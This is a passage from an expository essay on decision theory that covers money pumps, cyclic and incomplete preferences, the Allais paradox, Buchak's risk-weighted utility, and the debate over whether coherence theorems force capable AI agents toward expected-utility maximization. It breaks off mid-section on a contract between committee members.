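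Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, white or blue, and there are three bets on its color:

| Bet | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| 2 | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| 3 | $30 | $10 | $20 |

Bet 1 pays $20 more than bet 2 if the ball is blue, and $10 less if it is red or white. If missing out on $20 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on $10, she prefers bet 1 to bet 2. For the same reason, she prefers bet 2 to bet 3 and bet 3 to bet 1.

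All three bets pay the same amounts with the same probabilities, yet if she holds bet 1 and faces the pump that takes payment first, she will pay a penny to keep it. If she weighs large differences heavily without expecting to feel anything about them, her preferences really are cyclic and the pump applies in full.

If she does expect to feel regret, she has a better defense than Mr. S. Winning $10 after turning down $30 feels worse than winning $10 after turning down $20. If it is reasonable to want to avoid that feeling, the two outcomes count as different under Broome's limit. Once the outcomes include the regret, her preferences over them need not form a cycle, so the money pump is not an argument against them.

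### Fishburn's utility for pairs

Baumann mentions another approach, by the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who used a function φ that gives a number to each pair of options rather than to each option. The agent prefers A to B when φ(A, B) is positive. The function must satisfy φ(A, B) = −φ(B, A), so when outcomes are certain, it is a table of margins that meets the mirror condition.

For two gambles *p* and *q*, the margin is the average over every combination of their outcomes:

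φ(*p*, *q*) = the sum over all *x* and *y* of *p*(*x*) *q*(*y*) φ(*x*, *y*).

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the first gamble gives *x*, and *q*(*y*) is the probability that the second gives *y*. If φ(*x*, *y*) equals *u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*), the margin is the difference between the two gambles' average utilities. Fishburn's theory therefore includes ordinary expected utility as the special case in which the triangle identity holds, and it permits cycles in the other cases.

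Fishburn's theory also gives an agent with cyclic preferences a way to choose from the whole list. Suppose Mr. S. prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by a margin of 1, and consider a lottery that gives him each post with probability 1/3. Its margin over A is (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0, and the same is true for B and C, so he doesn't prefer any of the posts to the lottery. The minimax theorem that John von Neumann proved for games implies that every finite list has such a lottery. This answers the objection that someone with cyclic preferences will always wish he had chosen differently.

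The lottery does not protect Mr. S. from the pump. He could draw lots at the start and plan to keep A, take B or take C depending on the result. But if he drew A, he would still prefer C when the third offer came. Knowing this, he pays the penny at the first offer. So an agent who follows Fishburn's theory and looks ahead can end up paying for something he could have kept. To avoid this he needs resolute choice or something like it, which the theory doesn't include.

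### Baumann's case for comparative preferences

Baumann defends cycles among ordinary options, without any gambles. Fred is choosing his lunch. Pizza costs $2, spaghetti $4 and saltimbocca (a veal dish) $6, and he likes the more expensive dishes better. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann assigns these numbers to the advantages of each change:

| Change | Taste | Money | Total |
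|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza to spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Spaghetti to saltimbocca | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca to pizza | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Every total is positive, so Fred would welcome all three changes and end up back at pizza. The taste column sums to zero, as the triangle identity requires. The contradiction comes from the money column, where spending an extra $2 twice subtracts 0.002 but saving $4 adds 0.799.

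Baumann argues that the lunches have no separate scores to compare, because an option is desirable only in comparison with another option. In his view, preferences between pairs are basic and any utility has to come from them. He limits his claim to cases with at least two criteria, where at least one does not add up in a regular way. He would therefore call someone irrational who cared only about taste and still had a cycle among three fruits. He also rules out cycles that mix good options with bad ones, because a bad option would then beat a good one.

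He gives several replies to the money pump. One is that Fred would stop trading once he saw what was happening, which is true of the three-trade version but not of the version in which he is asked to pay first. Another is that the argument begs the question by assuming that Fred could have avoided intransitive preferences. But transitivity is not one of the five premises, so the argument isn't circular in any simple sense.

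Baumann's most serious reply is that even if Fred ends up irrational in some sense, he isn't to blame, because his preferences respond correctly to the facts about each pair of lunches and he has no better preferences to adopt. This amounts to rejecting the fifth premise, since it allows preferences to be acceptable even though they sometimes lead to trouble.

Against Baumann, the pump shows that Fred can't combine his cyclic preferences, the habit of acting on them with foresight, and a policy of never knowingly paying for what he could have for free. It doesn't show which of the three he should give up. Someone who finds the numbers in the money column strange will say he should give up the preferences, because the same $4 is almost worthless to him when he spends it in two steps and very valuable when he saves it in one. But that is a criticism of his attitude to money, and it doesn't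 depend on the pump.

### Cycles and full transitivity

Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it doesn't prove that rational preferences have a utility function. A utility function requires transitivity for ties as well as for strict preferences. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference.

Gustafsson gives the example of someone who likes sweet coffee but can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. Let A be a cup with three lumps, B a cup with one, and C a cup with two. She prefers A to B, but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the two ties would give A and B the same score. Yet the pump doesn't work on her. She has no reason to swap A for C at the third offer, so she can refuse all three offers and keep A for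 free.

One way to extend the argument is to turn her ties into strict preferences by adding small payments. Gustafsson assumes that if she is indifferent between two options, making one of them slightly worse always leads her to prefer the other. She then prefers C to A minus a small payment, and B to C minus an even smaller one. If the payments are small enough, this gives a strict cycle:

- A minus the larger payment over B,
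- B over C minus the smaller payment,
- C minus the smaller payment over A minus the larger payment.

But the added assumption is itself a special case of transitivity, as Gustafsson acknowledges. It may also be false of reasonable people. Someone with no preference between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston might still have none if the trip to Boston cost $1. Gustafsson regards such cases as preferential gaps instead of ties, and has a separate pump for them. (The section on missing comparisons discusses it.)

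The other extension, which Mongin traces to a paper that Gustafsson published in 2010, uses gambles. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
| H | B | C | A |
| K | C | A | B |

If event 1 happens, G gives the coffee drinker something she prefers to what H gives. If event 2 or 3 happens, she likes what G gives as much as what H gives. She should therefore prefer G to H, by a dominance principle. By the same reasoning, she should prefer H to K and K to G. These preferences form a strict cycle, so the money pump applies.

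But if the three events are equally likely, each gamble gives her the same one-third chance of each cup. A person who judges gambles only by their outcomes and probabilities, as in Fishburn's theory, is indifferent among all three. Baumann discusses two gambles with the same structure and concludes that anyone who gives up transitivity must also modify the dominance principle. The extended argument is therefore unlikely to persuade the people it is meant for, although someone who accepts dominance and the five premises must rule out more than strict cycles to be consistent.

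## Trade-offs and gambles decided one at a time

Separate judgements can waste resources even when preferences among the basic options form no cycle. Someone who always prefers saving more lives to fewer, or having more money to less, can still save fewer lives or end up with less money than she could have if she makes each decision without comparing it with the others.

### A hospital budget

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* discusses an experiment from 2000 about a hospital administrator named Robert, who can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry at him for even considering the question. But the other spending may save lives too. In the essay's example, the hospital could instead buy ten dialysis machines, which cost $100,000 and save three lives each.

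Suppose Robert cares only about the total number of lives saved. He has $6 million to divide between a heart ward and infection control, and neither can use more than $4 million.

| Lives saved by | Heart ward | Infection control |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 10 | 12 |
| Second million | 6 | 9 |
| Third million | 4 | 7 |
| Fourth million | 2 | 5 |

Robert considers the heart ward first. He can't bring himself to turn patients away, so he gives it $4 million, and infection control gets the other $2 million. This saves 22 lives in the heart ward and 21 through infection control, for a total of 43. The heart ward's fourth million saves two lives at $500,000 each, but a third million for infection control would have saved seven at about $143,000 each. Moving $1 million from the heart ward to infection control raises the total to 48, and moving a second million raises it to 49.

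The best plan funds every million that saves at least five lives and rejects the rest, as if Robert would pay up to $200,000 for a life in either program. Moving money around can't improve this plan, because taking a million from something he funds loses at least five lives, and spending it on something he rejected saves at most four. If he doesn't use the same price per life in both programs, he turns down some spending that saves more lives per dollar than spending he approves, so he could save more lives by moving money between them.

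This last step assumes that Robert can move money in suitable amounts. In one of the essay's examples, he has $4 million left and cannot afford a $5 million option that saves 15 lives. He may have to spend the $4 million on saving eight, even though that saves fewer lives per dollar.

The common price describes Robert's spending, but he does not need to have it in mind. Any price between $200,000 and $250,000 fits the best plan equally well. He could also find that plan by moving money around until no further change improved the result, without putting a dollar value on a life.

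Robert might also care more about some lives than others, in which case the total doesn't measure what he wants. He could still be wasteful, as the essay shows with an example about fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with, because she bought two oranges at four apples each and sold them for two and three.

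The essay concludes that Alice's trades should fit some fixed relative value of apples and oranges, but her trades can be consistent without one. She might reasonably trade four apples for an orange when she has no oranges, and only two when she has several. A utility function over whole baskets of fruit allows this but still rules out her three trades, because each trade would have to raise her utility, yet she ends with a worse basket than she started with. The essay describes its demonstrations as intuitive arguments, not proofs.

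### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A gamble divides probability among outcomes, much as a budget divides money among programs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out when an agent's preferences between gambles fit a single set of utilities. They treated the probabilities as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem*, a page on an online forum about rationality, lists their four axioms. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles. The other two, in plain words, are:

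- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability of getting A, and otherwise C, that she likes exactly as much as B.
- **Independence.** A is at least as good as B if and only if a chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.

The theorem is that an agent meets all four axioms if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities such that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

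Suppose the agent can win nothing, $1 million or $5 million, and prefers more money to less. By continuity, she is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a chance *q* of $5 million, for some probability *q*. Let the utilities be 0 for nothing, *q* for $1 million and 1 for $5 million.

Now take any gamble over these outcomes. By independence, replacing $1 million with a *q* chance of $5 million makes the gamble neither better nor worse. Only $5 million and nothing then remain as outcomes, and the chance of $5 million is

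*P*($5 million) + *q* · *P*($1 million),

which is the expected utility of the original gamble. She can reduce every gamble to this form, and she prefers whichever gives the higher chance of $5 million. For example, if *q* is 0.85, a gamble with a 20% chance of $5 million and a 40% chance of $1 million is worth 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.54 to her. She therefore prefers it to a 50% chance of $5 million.

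An ordinal utility function over gambles needs a number for every gamble, and there are infinitely many. The theorem reduces them to one number per outcome. In this example, two of the three numbers only fix the scale, so *q* alone determines the table.

Continuity can be disputed. Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. She would pay some fixed amount to remove even the tiniest risk. Gustafsson considers this irrational but calls the argument against her preferences only "almost" a money pump, because the person gets something for her money.

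### The Allais pattern

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a simplified version:

| | Safer gamble | Riskier gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 90% chance of $5 million |
| Second choice | 50% chance of $1 million | 45% chance of $5 million |

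In both choices, the remaining probability is the chance of winning nothing. Suppose someone takes the sure million in the first choice because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. In the second choice she will probably win nothing either way, so she accepts a slightly lower chance of a much larger prize. Each decision seems sensible by itself.

Write *u*(1) and *u*(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and let the utility of nothing be 0. Her first choice requires

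*u*(1) > 0.9 · *u*(5).

Her second requires 0.45 · *u*(5) > 0.5 · *u*(1). Doubling both sides gives

0.9 · *u*(5) > *u*(1),

which contradicts the first requirement. No utility function over money allows both choices if she maximizes expected utility.

As in the hospital, the problem is an inconsistent exchange rate. Both choices let her trade every ten percentage points of chance at $1 million for nine points of chance at $5 million. She refuses that trade in the first choice and accepts it in the second. She should take the riskier gamble both times if the extra $4 million is worth more than one-ninth as much to her as the first million, and the safer gamble both times if it is worth less.

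Her preferences need not contain a cycle, since she could rank the four gambles from best to worst and give each an ordinal utility. The contradiction appears only when the utilities of the gambles have to be calculated from the utilities of the prizes.

In Allais's original version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that an 89% chance of $1 million is replaced with an 89% chance of nothing in both options. Under independence, this shouldn't affect which option someone chooses.

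Fewer than half of subjects showed the Allais pattern in three experiments that the philosopher Lara Buchak reviews in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), though writers on the subject often say that most people show it. About 40% of subjects made both Allais choices in two experiments that Kenneth MacCrimmon published in 1968, as did 14 of 38 in a 2003 study by Adam Oliver, which used health outcomes instead of money. More people found the reasoning behind the choices attractive. When MacCrimmon asked which of two written arguments was more logical, 80% of subjects in one experiment and 50% in the other picked the one for the Allais choices.

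### The argument from sequential choice

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses a thought experiment to argue that the pattern wastes money. A switch has two settings, "safe" for the sure $1 million and "risky" for the 90% chance of $5 million. In one minute, an experimenter will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets nothing, and if it lands tails, she gets the option the switch is set to.

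The switch starts on "safe", which gives her a 50% chance of $1 million. Moving it to "risky" would give her a 45% chance of $5 million, which she prefers, so she pays a penny to move it. The coin lands tails. She now faces the first choice and prefers the sure million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back, which leaves her two pennies poorer than if she had left it alone.

Like the three-trade pump in the previous section, this works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knew about the second offer, she would see that paying the first penny would only lead her to pay another, so she would leave the switch on "safe".

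Gustafsson has a version that works on an agent with foresight. Applied to the switch, it starts on "risky". Before the toss, she can pay a penny to lock it there. If she doesn't, and the coin lands tails, she can move it to "safe" for free. She has three possible plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to lock the switch | Nothing, minus 1¢ | 90% chance of $5 million, minus 1¢ |
| Don't lock it, and leave it on "risky" | Nothing | 90% chance of $5 million |
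| Don't lock it, and move it to "safe" | Nothing | $1 million |

She predicts that after tails she would move the switch to "safe", so leaving it unlocked would give her a 50% chance of $1 million. She prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, even after paying a penny, so she pays for the lock. But the plan in the middle row was also available, and it leaves her a penny richer whatever happens.

The argument relies on the same premises as the money pump for agents who look ahead. One of them, Decision-Tree Separability, is that after tails she should consider only what she can still get and ignore what would have happened on heads. A resolute agent rejects this premise. She plans to leave the switch on "risky" and does so, because the plan as a whole gives her the gamble she wanted. Gustafsson objects, as described in the previous section, that such an agent acts against her own preference when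 the time comes.

The argument also assumes that she values a 50% chance of a 90% chance the same as a 45% chance. Someone who cares about how many stages a gamble has could deny this, but she would have to explain why the number matters.

### Certainty and regret as part of the outcome

A review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two ways to defend the Allais pattern. One is to redescribe the choices so that they fit expected utility theory, and the other is to reject the theory.

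The agent can redescribe the outcomes by treating nothing after turning down a sure million as worse than nothing from a gamble she would probably have lost anyway. Suppose her utilities are 85 for $1 million, 100 for $5 million, 0 for ordinary nothing, and −60 for nothing after turning down a sure million. The 90% gamble is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84, so she takes the sure million. In the second choice there is no sure million to turn down, so the 45% gamble is worth 45 and the 50% gamble 42.5, and she takes the 45% gamble. Both choices maximize her expected utility.

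This reply keeps all four axioms but rejects the premise that the amount of money fully describes the outcome. It also answers the argument about the switch. If she leaves the switch unlocked and on "risky", she will have turned down a sure million whenever the coin lands tails, so losing will hurt more. That plan is worth only half of 84, or 42, while locking the switch is worth 45 minus a penny. The penny buys protection from regret, which she could not have had for free.

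*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* considers a related defense, that certainty itself is valuable. Certainty might help people plan, but the essay argues that this benefit should grow smoothly as an outcome becomes more likely, and that nobody makes many plans in the minute before the gamble. The agent might also enjoy feeling certain. According to the essay, someone can value that feeling, but a minute of it probably isn't worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million.

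This answer works better against explanations based on the pleasure of certainty than against those based on regret, because someone who turned down a million dollars and won nothing might regret it for years. But regret doesn't explain every case. Suppose the prizes go to a charity, and the agent will never learn which gamble she chose or what it paid. If she still makes the Allais choices, she can't be trying to avoid regret. She could say that the outcomes differ in some other way, but she would need a reason to care about that difference, as with any redescription discussed in the previous section.

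### Buchak's risk-weighted utility

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak defends the Allais pattern without changing the outcomes. In expected utility theory, someone who prefers $50 to a coin toss for $100 must get more utility from the first $50 than from the second. Buchak thinks the person may value both equally but still care more about a guaranteed result than about the chance of a better one.

Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin to show the problem with explaining all such caution by the utility of money. Suppose someone would turn down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $110, however rich or poor she was. Expected utility theory then implies that she would also turn down a coin toss between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount of money, though few people are that cautious.

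Buchak therefore adds a risk function *r*, which says how much weight the agent gives to a probability *p* of doing better than the worst outcome. A gamble with two outcomes is worth

*u*(worse) + *r*(*p*) · (*u*(better) − *u*(worse)).

The function *r* never decreases, with *r*(0) = 0 and *r*(1) = 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) is lower than *p*, the worse outcome counts for more than it does in expected utility. For example, with *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utility equal to dollars, a fair coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth $25 instead of $50.

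That function reproduces the choices in Allais's original version but not the simplified ones. The ratio of 0.45² to 0.5² is 0.81, the same as 0.9², so the two choices still require opposite things of *u*(1) and *u*(5). The function *r*(*p*) = *p*/(2 − *p*) does work. With the same utilities as before, 85 for $1 million and 100 for $5 million, and every kind of nothing worth 0, the results are:

| Gamble | Expected utility | *r*(*p*) | Risk-weighted utility |
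|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 85 | 1 | 85 |
| 90% chance of $5 million | 90 | 0.818 | 81.8 |
| 50% chance of $1 million | 42.5 | 0.333 | 28.3 |
| 45% chance of $5 million | 45 | 0.290 | 29.0 |

She would take the riskier gamble both times if she maximized expected utility, but with risk-weighted utility she takes the sure million in the first choice and the 45% chance of $5 million in the second.

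Buchak's theory rejects independence but keeps a weaker condition: trade-offs must be consistent only between gambles in which the events have the same order from worst to best result. Suppose a coin toss pays $0 on heads and $170 on tails. With utility equal to dollars and the risk function in the table, the agent would give up $20 on tails for an extra $10 on heads, because heads is the worse result and she gives it twice the weight. If the toss instead pays $100 on heads and $70 on tails, she would refuse the same trade, because tails is now the worse result. Buchak compares this to the view that it may be fair to take $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but not the reverse.

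An agent like this can miss a certain profit if she judges each bet separately. Buchak discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce. Jacob values money in proportion to its amount and has *r*(*p*) = *p*². One bookmaker offers to sell him, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3. A second bookmaker offers to buy the same bet for 50 cents. Taken alone, the bet is worth 9 cents to Jacob, so he turns down the first offer. He would want 51 cents to take on the risk of paying out the dollar, so he turns down the second offer too. Accepting both would have earned him 40 cents for certain.

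Buchak replies that if Jacob knows about both offers, he should judge them as a package and accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, missing the profit is not irrational. This is a good answer for Jacob, who has no reason to abandon his plan because he will want to sell the bet for 50 cents once he owns it. The agent with the switch is in a harder position, because her best plan is to leave it unlocked and on "risky", but after tails she will want to move it to "safe". To avoid paying the penny, she has to be resolute and reject Decision-Tree Separability. If she keeps that premise, she has to deny that paying the penny shows that her preferences are irrational.

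Joyce also argues that the Allais pattern may come from two ordinary mistakes. People give losses too much weight, and the wording of a choice can change what they count as a loss. If so, someone offered a sure million may treat it as already hers. Buchak answers that people's reasons vary. In Oliver's study, seven of the people who showed the pattern explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's theory, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's explanation, and three gave a mixture. Seven people are too few to show which explanation is more common.

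Giving up independence also makes it harder to make decisions separately. Under expected utility theory, an agent can calculate the value of a lottery ticket once and use that number whenever the ticket is a prize in a larger gamble. Under Buchak's theory, the ticket's contribution depends on what else the larger gamble might pay, so the agent can't reuse the number this way.

The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg point out that this applies to $1 million too, because nobody knows how well the money will turn out for them. When they replaced each prize with a bell-shaped spread of possible utilities, risk functions like *p*² no longer produced the Allais pattern unless the spread was implausibly narrow. Buchak found that lopsided spreads, in which a million dollars usually turns out well but occasionally badly, can bring the pattern back. She also argues that people asked about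 the Allais choices treat the money as a final outcome, as they would in any thought experiment.

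## Missing comparisons and the dispute over coherence theorems

The arguments in the last two sections mostly concern agents who can compare every pair of options. Some people can't compare certain pairs, even after careful thought. This violates completeness, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether it puts the agent at any disadvantage.

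### Gaps and ties

The person in the earlier example has no preference between a free trip to Austin (A) and a free trip to Boston (B). One way to test whether she is indifferent is to add a $1 fee to the Austin trip and call this worse option A−. If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer B to A−. If she still has no preference, she has a preferential gap between A and B. A large enough fee would still give her a preference, since she would choose Boston if the Austin trip cost $2,000.

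If she has to choose between A and B, she may toss a coin, but she could do that with a tie or with a gap. Her win-or-loss table is:

| Row against column | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 1 | blank |
| **A−** | 0 | 0.5 | blank |
| **B** | blank | blank | 0.5 |

Filling the blanks with 0.5, or with 0 in a table of margins, would make A as good as B and B as good as A−. A and A− would then have the same utility, but she prefers A, so no utility function represents her preferences.

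Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, show that this pattern is the only obstacle. They call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. If her preferences are transitive and not strongly incomplete, every blank can safely become a tie, and a utility function exists.

A gap also differs from a comparison that nobody has asked the agent to make. If a researcher hasn't asked about a pair, they may be able to work out the entry from other entries using the triangle identity. They can't do this for a gap, because the agent has no answer for that pair.

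### Several utility functions instead of one

A set of utility functions can represent the traveler even though a single one can't. She prefers one option to another only if every function in the set gives it a higher utility. Two are enough here:

| | A | A− | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Function 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 |

Under both functions, A scores 0.1 higher than A−. A scores 1 higher than B under the first function and 1 lower under the second, so she has no preference between A and B.

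In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth interprets such a set as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee refuses to swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and also refuses the reverse swap. An indifferent agent would accept either swap.

Wentworth notes that a committee like this can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycle. He counts the agent as preferring A to C whenever a chain of preferences leads from A to C. One way to build the committee is to appoint two members for each missing comparison between options X and Y, one who ranks X above Y and another who ranks Y above X. Both must agree with every preference the agent does have, and such rankings always exist. The smallest committee that works may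 have far fewer members. Mathematicians call its size the order dimension, which is two in both the pizza and trip examples.

Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Traders accept only deals that leave none of them worse off, so nobody can exploit the market with a series of trades. But the market's behavior depends on who holds the wealth, which depends on past trades. Traders won't give their wealth away, so the market never moves from one distribution of wealth to another merely at an outsider's request.

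A set of utility functions also helps with gambles. Let B− be the Boston trip with a $1 fee, and consider two gambles on a coin toss:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B |
| Gamble 2 | B− | A− |

Both gambles give the traveler an equal chance of each city, but with gamble 2 she always pays $1. Whichever way the coin lands, she has no preference between what the two gambles give her. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that in cases like this she is still rationally required to prefer the gamble that gives the same chances of better outcomes, which here is gamble 1. The committee also prefers gamble 1, because each member gives it an expected utility of 1.5 and gamble 2 an expected utility of 1.4.

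### The pump against gaps

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against gaps in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it. Suppose the traveler holds A and a trader offers to swap it for B. She has no preference, so she might accept. The trader then offers to swap B for A−, and she might accept that too. She would then have paid $1 to end up with the trip she started with. If she decides each offer by tossing a coin, this happens one time in four.

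In the pump against cycles, Mr. S. preferred each option that led to his loss, whereas here the traveler could refuse either swap without acting against her preferences. To use this pump against her, a critic has to argue that preferences are faulty if they merely permit a loss.

Wentworth's committee avoids the loss by refusing every trade that a member dislikes. But this rule fails if the trader first offers B for A and then A+ for B, where A+ is the Austin trip with a $1 bonus. The committee vetoes the first swap, so it keeps A when it could have had A+.

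### What the cited theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote *There are no coherence theorems* in 2023 to challenge the argument that capable artificial agents will avoid dominated strategies and will therefore maximize expected utility. He checked the theorems that people cite for this link, and found that none of them establishes it:

| Result | What it proves | What it leaves out |
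|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Agents who meet certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility | Dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Limits on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions work like probabilities | Preferences and dominated strategies |
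| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Gustafsson's book gives a money-pump argument for each von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. But Thornley notes that the arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they lose a premise if the argument for completeness fails. Their conclusions are also not theorems, because they depend on disputable premises about how agents choose.

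Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied in the comments that the missing assumptions are easy to supply. He argued that the money pump against cyclic preferences justifies transitivity. If an agent can't compare two goods, it has no reason to object when a trader swaps them in whichever direction helps complete a pump. Adding the complete class theorem, he said, then gives at least one coherence theorem.

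Thornley answered that the pump rules out cycles but not every failure of transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A. But if it knows about the offers in advance, it can see that choosing C would leave it with A minus two pennies, so it chooses A. Thornley also thinks an agent can avoid the pump against gaps by following a rule described below.

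Yudkowsky objected that the complete class theorem doesn't apply to a rock either, since a rock also has no ordered preferences, and that this hardly refutes the theorem. He asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent whose actions were incoherent but not dominated. Thornley replied that a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. Thornley also described an agent with a gap in its preferences like the traveler's, but Yudkowsky had asked to see what such an agent would do.

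Part of this exchange is about what counts as a coherence theorem. Both men accept that the complete class theorem is true. A coherence theorem exists if it may assume completeness and transitivity, but none of the results in the table qualifies if it has to derive them from the avoidance of dominated strategies alone.

They also disagree about how capable agents will behave, which is not a matter of definition. Thornley concedes that anyone who tries to build the most powerful agent possible, without much understanding of it, could well end up with something close to an expected utility maximizer. But he denies that the threat of dominated strategies would turn a capable agent with gaps in its preferences into an expected utility maximizer.

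### A rule that defeats the pump

Thornley's rule is never to choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. If the traveler swaps A for B, she has turned down A, so she then refuses A−, which is worse than A, and keeps B. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps A, so she loses nothing either way.

The rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she uses backward induction. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, so she has to take Z. This goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But then Z would also be worse than X, so she would have foreseen that turning down X could only lead to something worse, and she would have taken X.

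She can also avoid missing a gain. If she knows that she can swap B for A+, she should accept B, because the two swaps together leave her with something better than A.

Thornley's rule violates Decision-Tree Separability, since whether the traveler may take A− depends on what she has already refused. Gustafsson would call this irrational. But the rule is less demanding than resolute choice, which required Mr. S. to turn down a post he preferred, because the traveler only has to turn down something she doesn't prefer. Thornley adds that designers of artificial agents need to know whether an agent can follow the rule, and it can, whether or not philosophers call it rational.

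*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) develops a more general rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each step, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable to her now and wasn't worse than another such plan at an earlier step. When the traveler holds B, keeping it and swapping it for A− are both acceptable. But at the start, ending up with A− was worse than keeping A, so she keeps B.

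Petersen takes the test for an acceptable plan from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rationality requires only that no loop of "at least as good as" judgements contains a strict preference, so preferences need not be complete or transitive. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, but has never formed a view about how X compares with Z. Bradley's test first eliminates Y, because X is better. It then eliminates Z, because Z is no better than Y, which has already been eliminated.

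Petersen proves that an agent who combines backward induction with Dynamic Strong Maximality never follows a dominated plan, even when she is uncertain what will happen. Backward induction with Bradley's test alone doesn't guarantee this. An agent who simply picks a new plan at every step also avoids dominated plans, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.

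### Whether the rule fills in the gaps

One commenter objected that Thornley's rule gradually completes the agent's preferences, because each choice she makes between unranked options limits her later choices. For example, suppose the traveler chooses between A and B this year and between A− and B next year, and each utility function adds up the values of the two trips.

| Plan | Function 1 | Function 2 | Complete ranking that fits |
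|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | 3 | A, B, A− |
| A, then A− | 3.9 | 1.9 | A, A−, B |
| B, then B | 2 | 4 | B, A, A− |
| B, then A− | 2.9 | 2.9 | None |

The last plan is dominated, because both functions give a higher score to A followed by B. Each of the other plans fits a complete ranking that puts A above A−. So if she avoids the dominated plan, someone who watches her make these two choices can't distinguish her from an agent with a utility function.

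Thornley accepts that the rule can resolve gaps over time, but says that an agent would have to face a wide range of choices before it resolved them all, which might take a very long time or never happen. He also notes that following the rule creates a preference for B over A− if "prefer" just means reliably choosing B, but not if it also means taking every opportunity to make B more likely and A− less likely.

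Petersen replies to the same worry by distinguishing what an agent may choose from what it does choose. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but this doesn't show that it had to choose the hay. In the trips example, several copies of the traveler might follow different plans, so that all three undominated plans are followed by at least one copy. No single utility function could make all three plans best, because A would have to be as good as B, and B as good as A−.

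Wentworth answered that this moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. The agent's actual behavior may matter more to the people it affects than the other choices it could have made.

Petersen agrees that gaps can disappear when an agent discovers options it had never considered. If the traveler chooses B over A and then unexpectedly gets an offer of A−, the rule makes her keep B. But he proves that this process has a limit. Suppose the options divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices the agent faces, there are at least as many options as classes among which its choice is sure to stay free. If A and A− are in one class and B is in another, A and B are two such options.

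### A contract between committee members

Wentworth had argued in 2019 that there was nothing wrong with a committee that refuses to trade in either direction. He and Lorell now argue that its members would do better by signing a contract. Their example gives John and David these utilities for pizza toppings:

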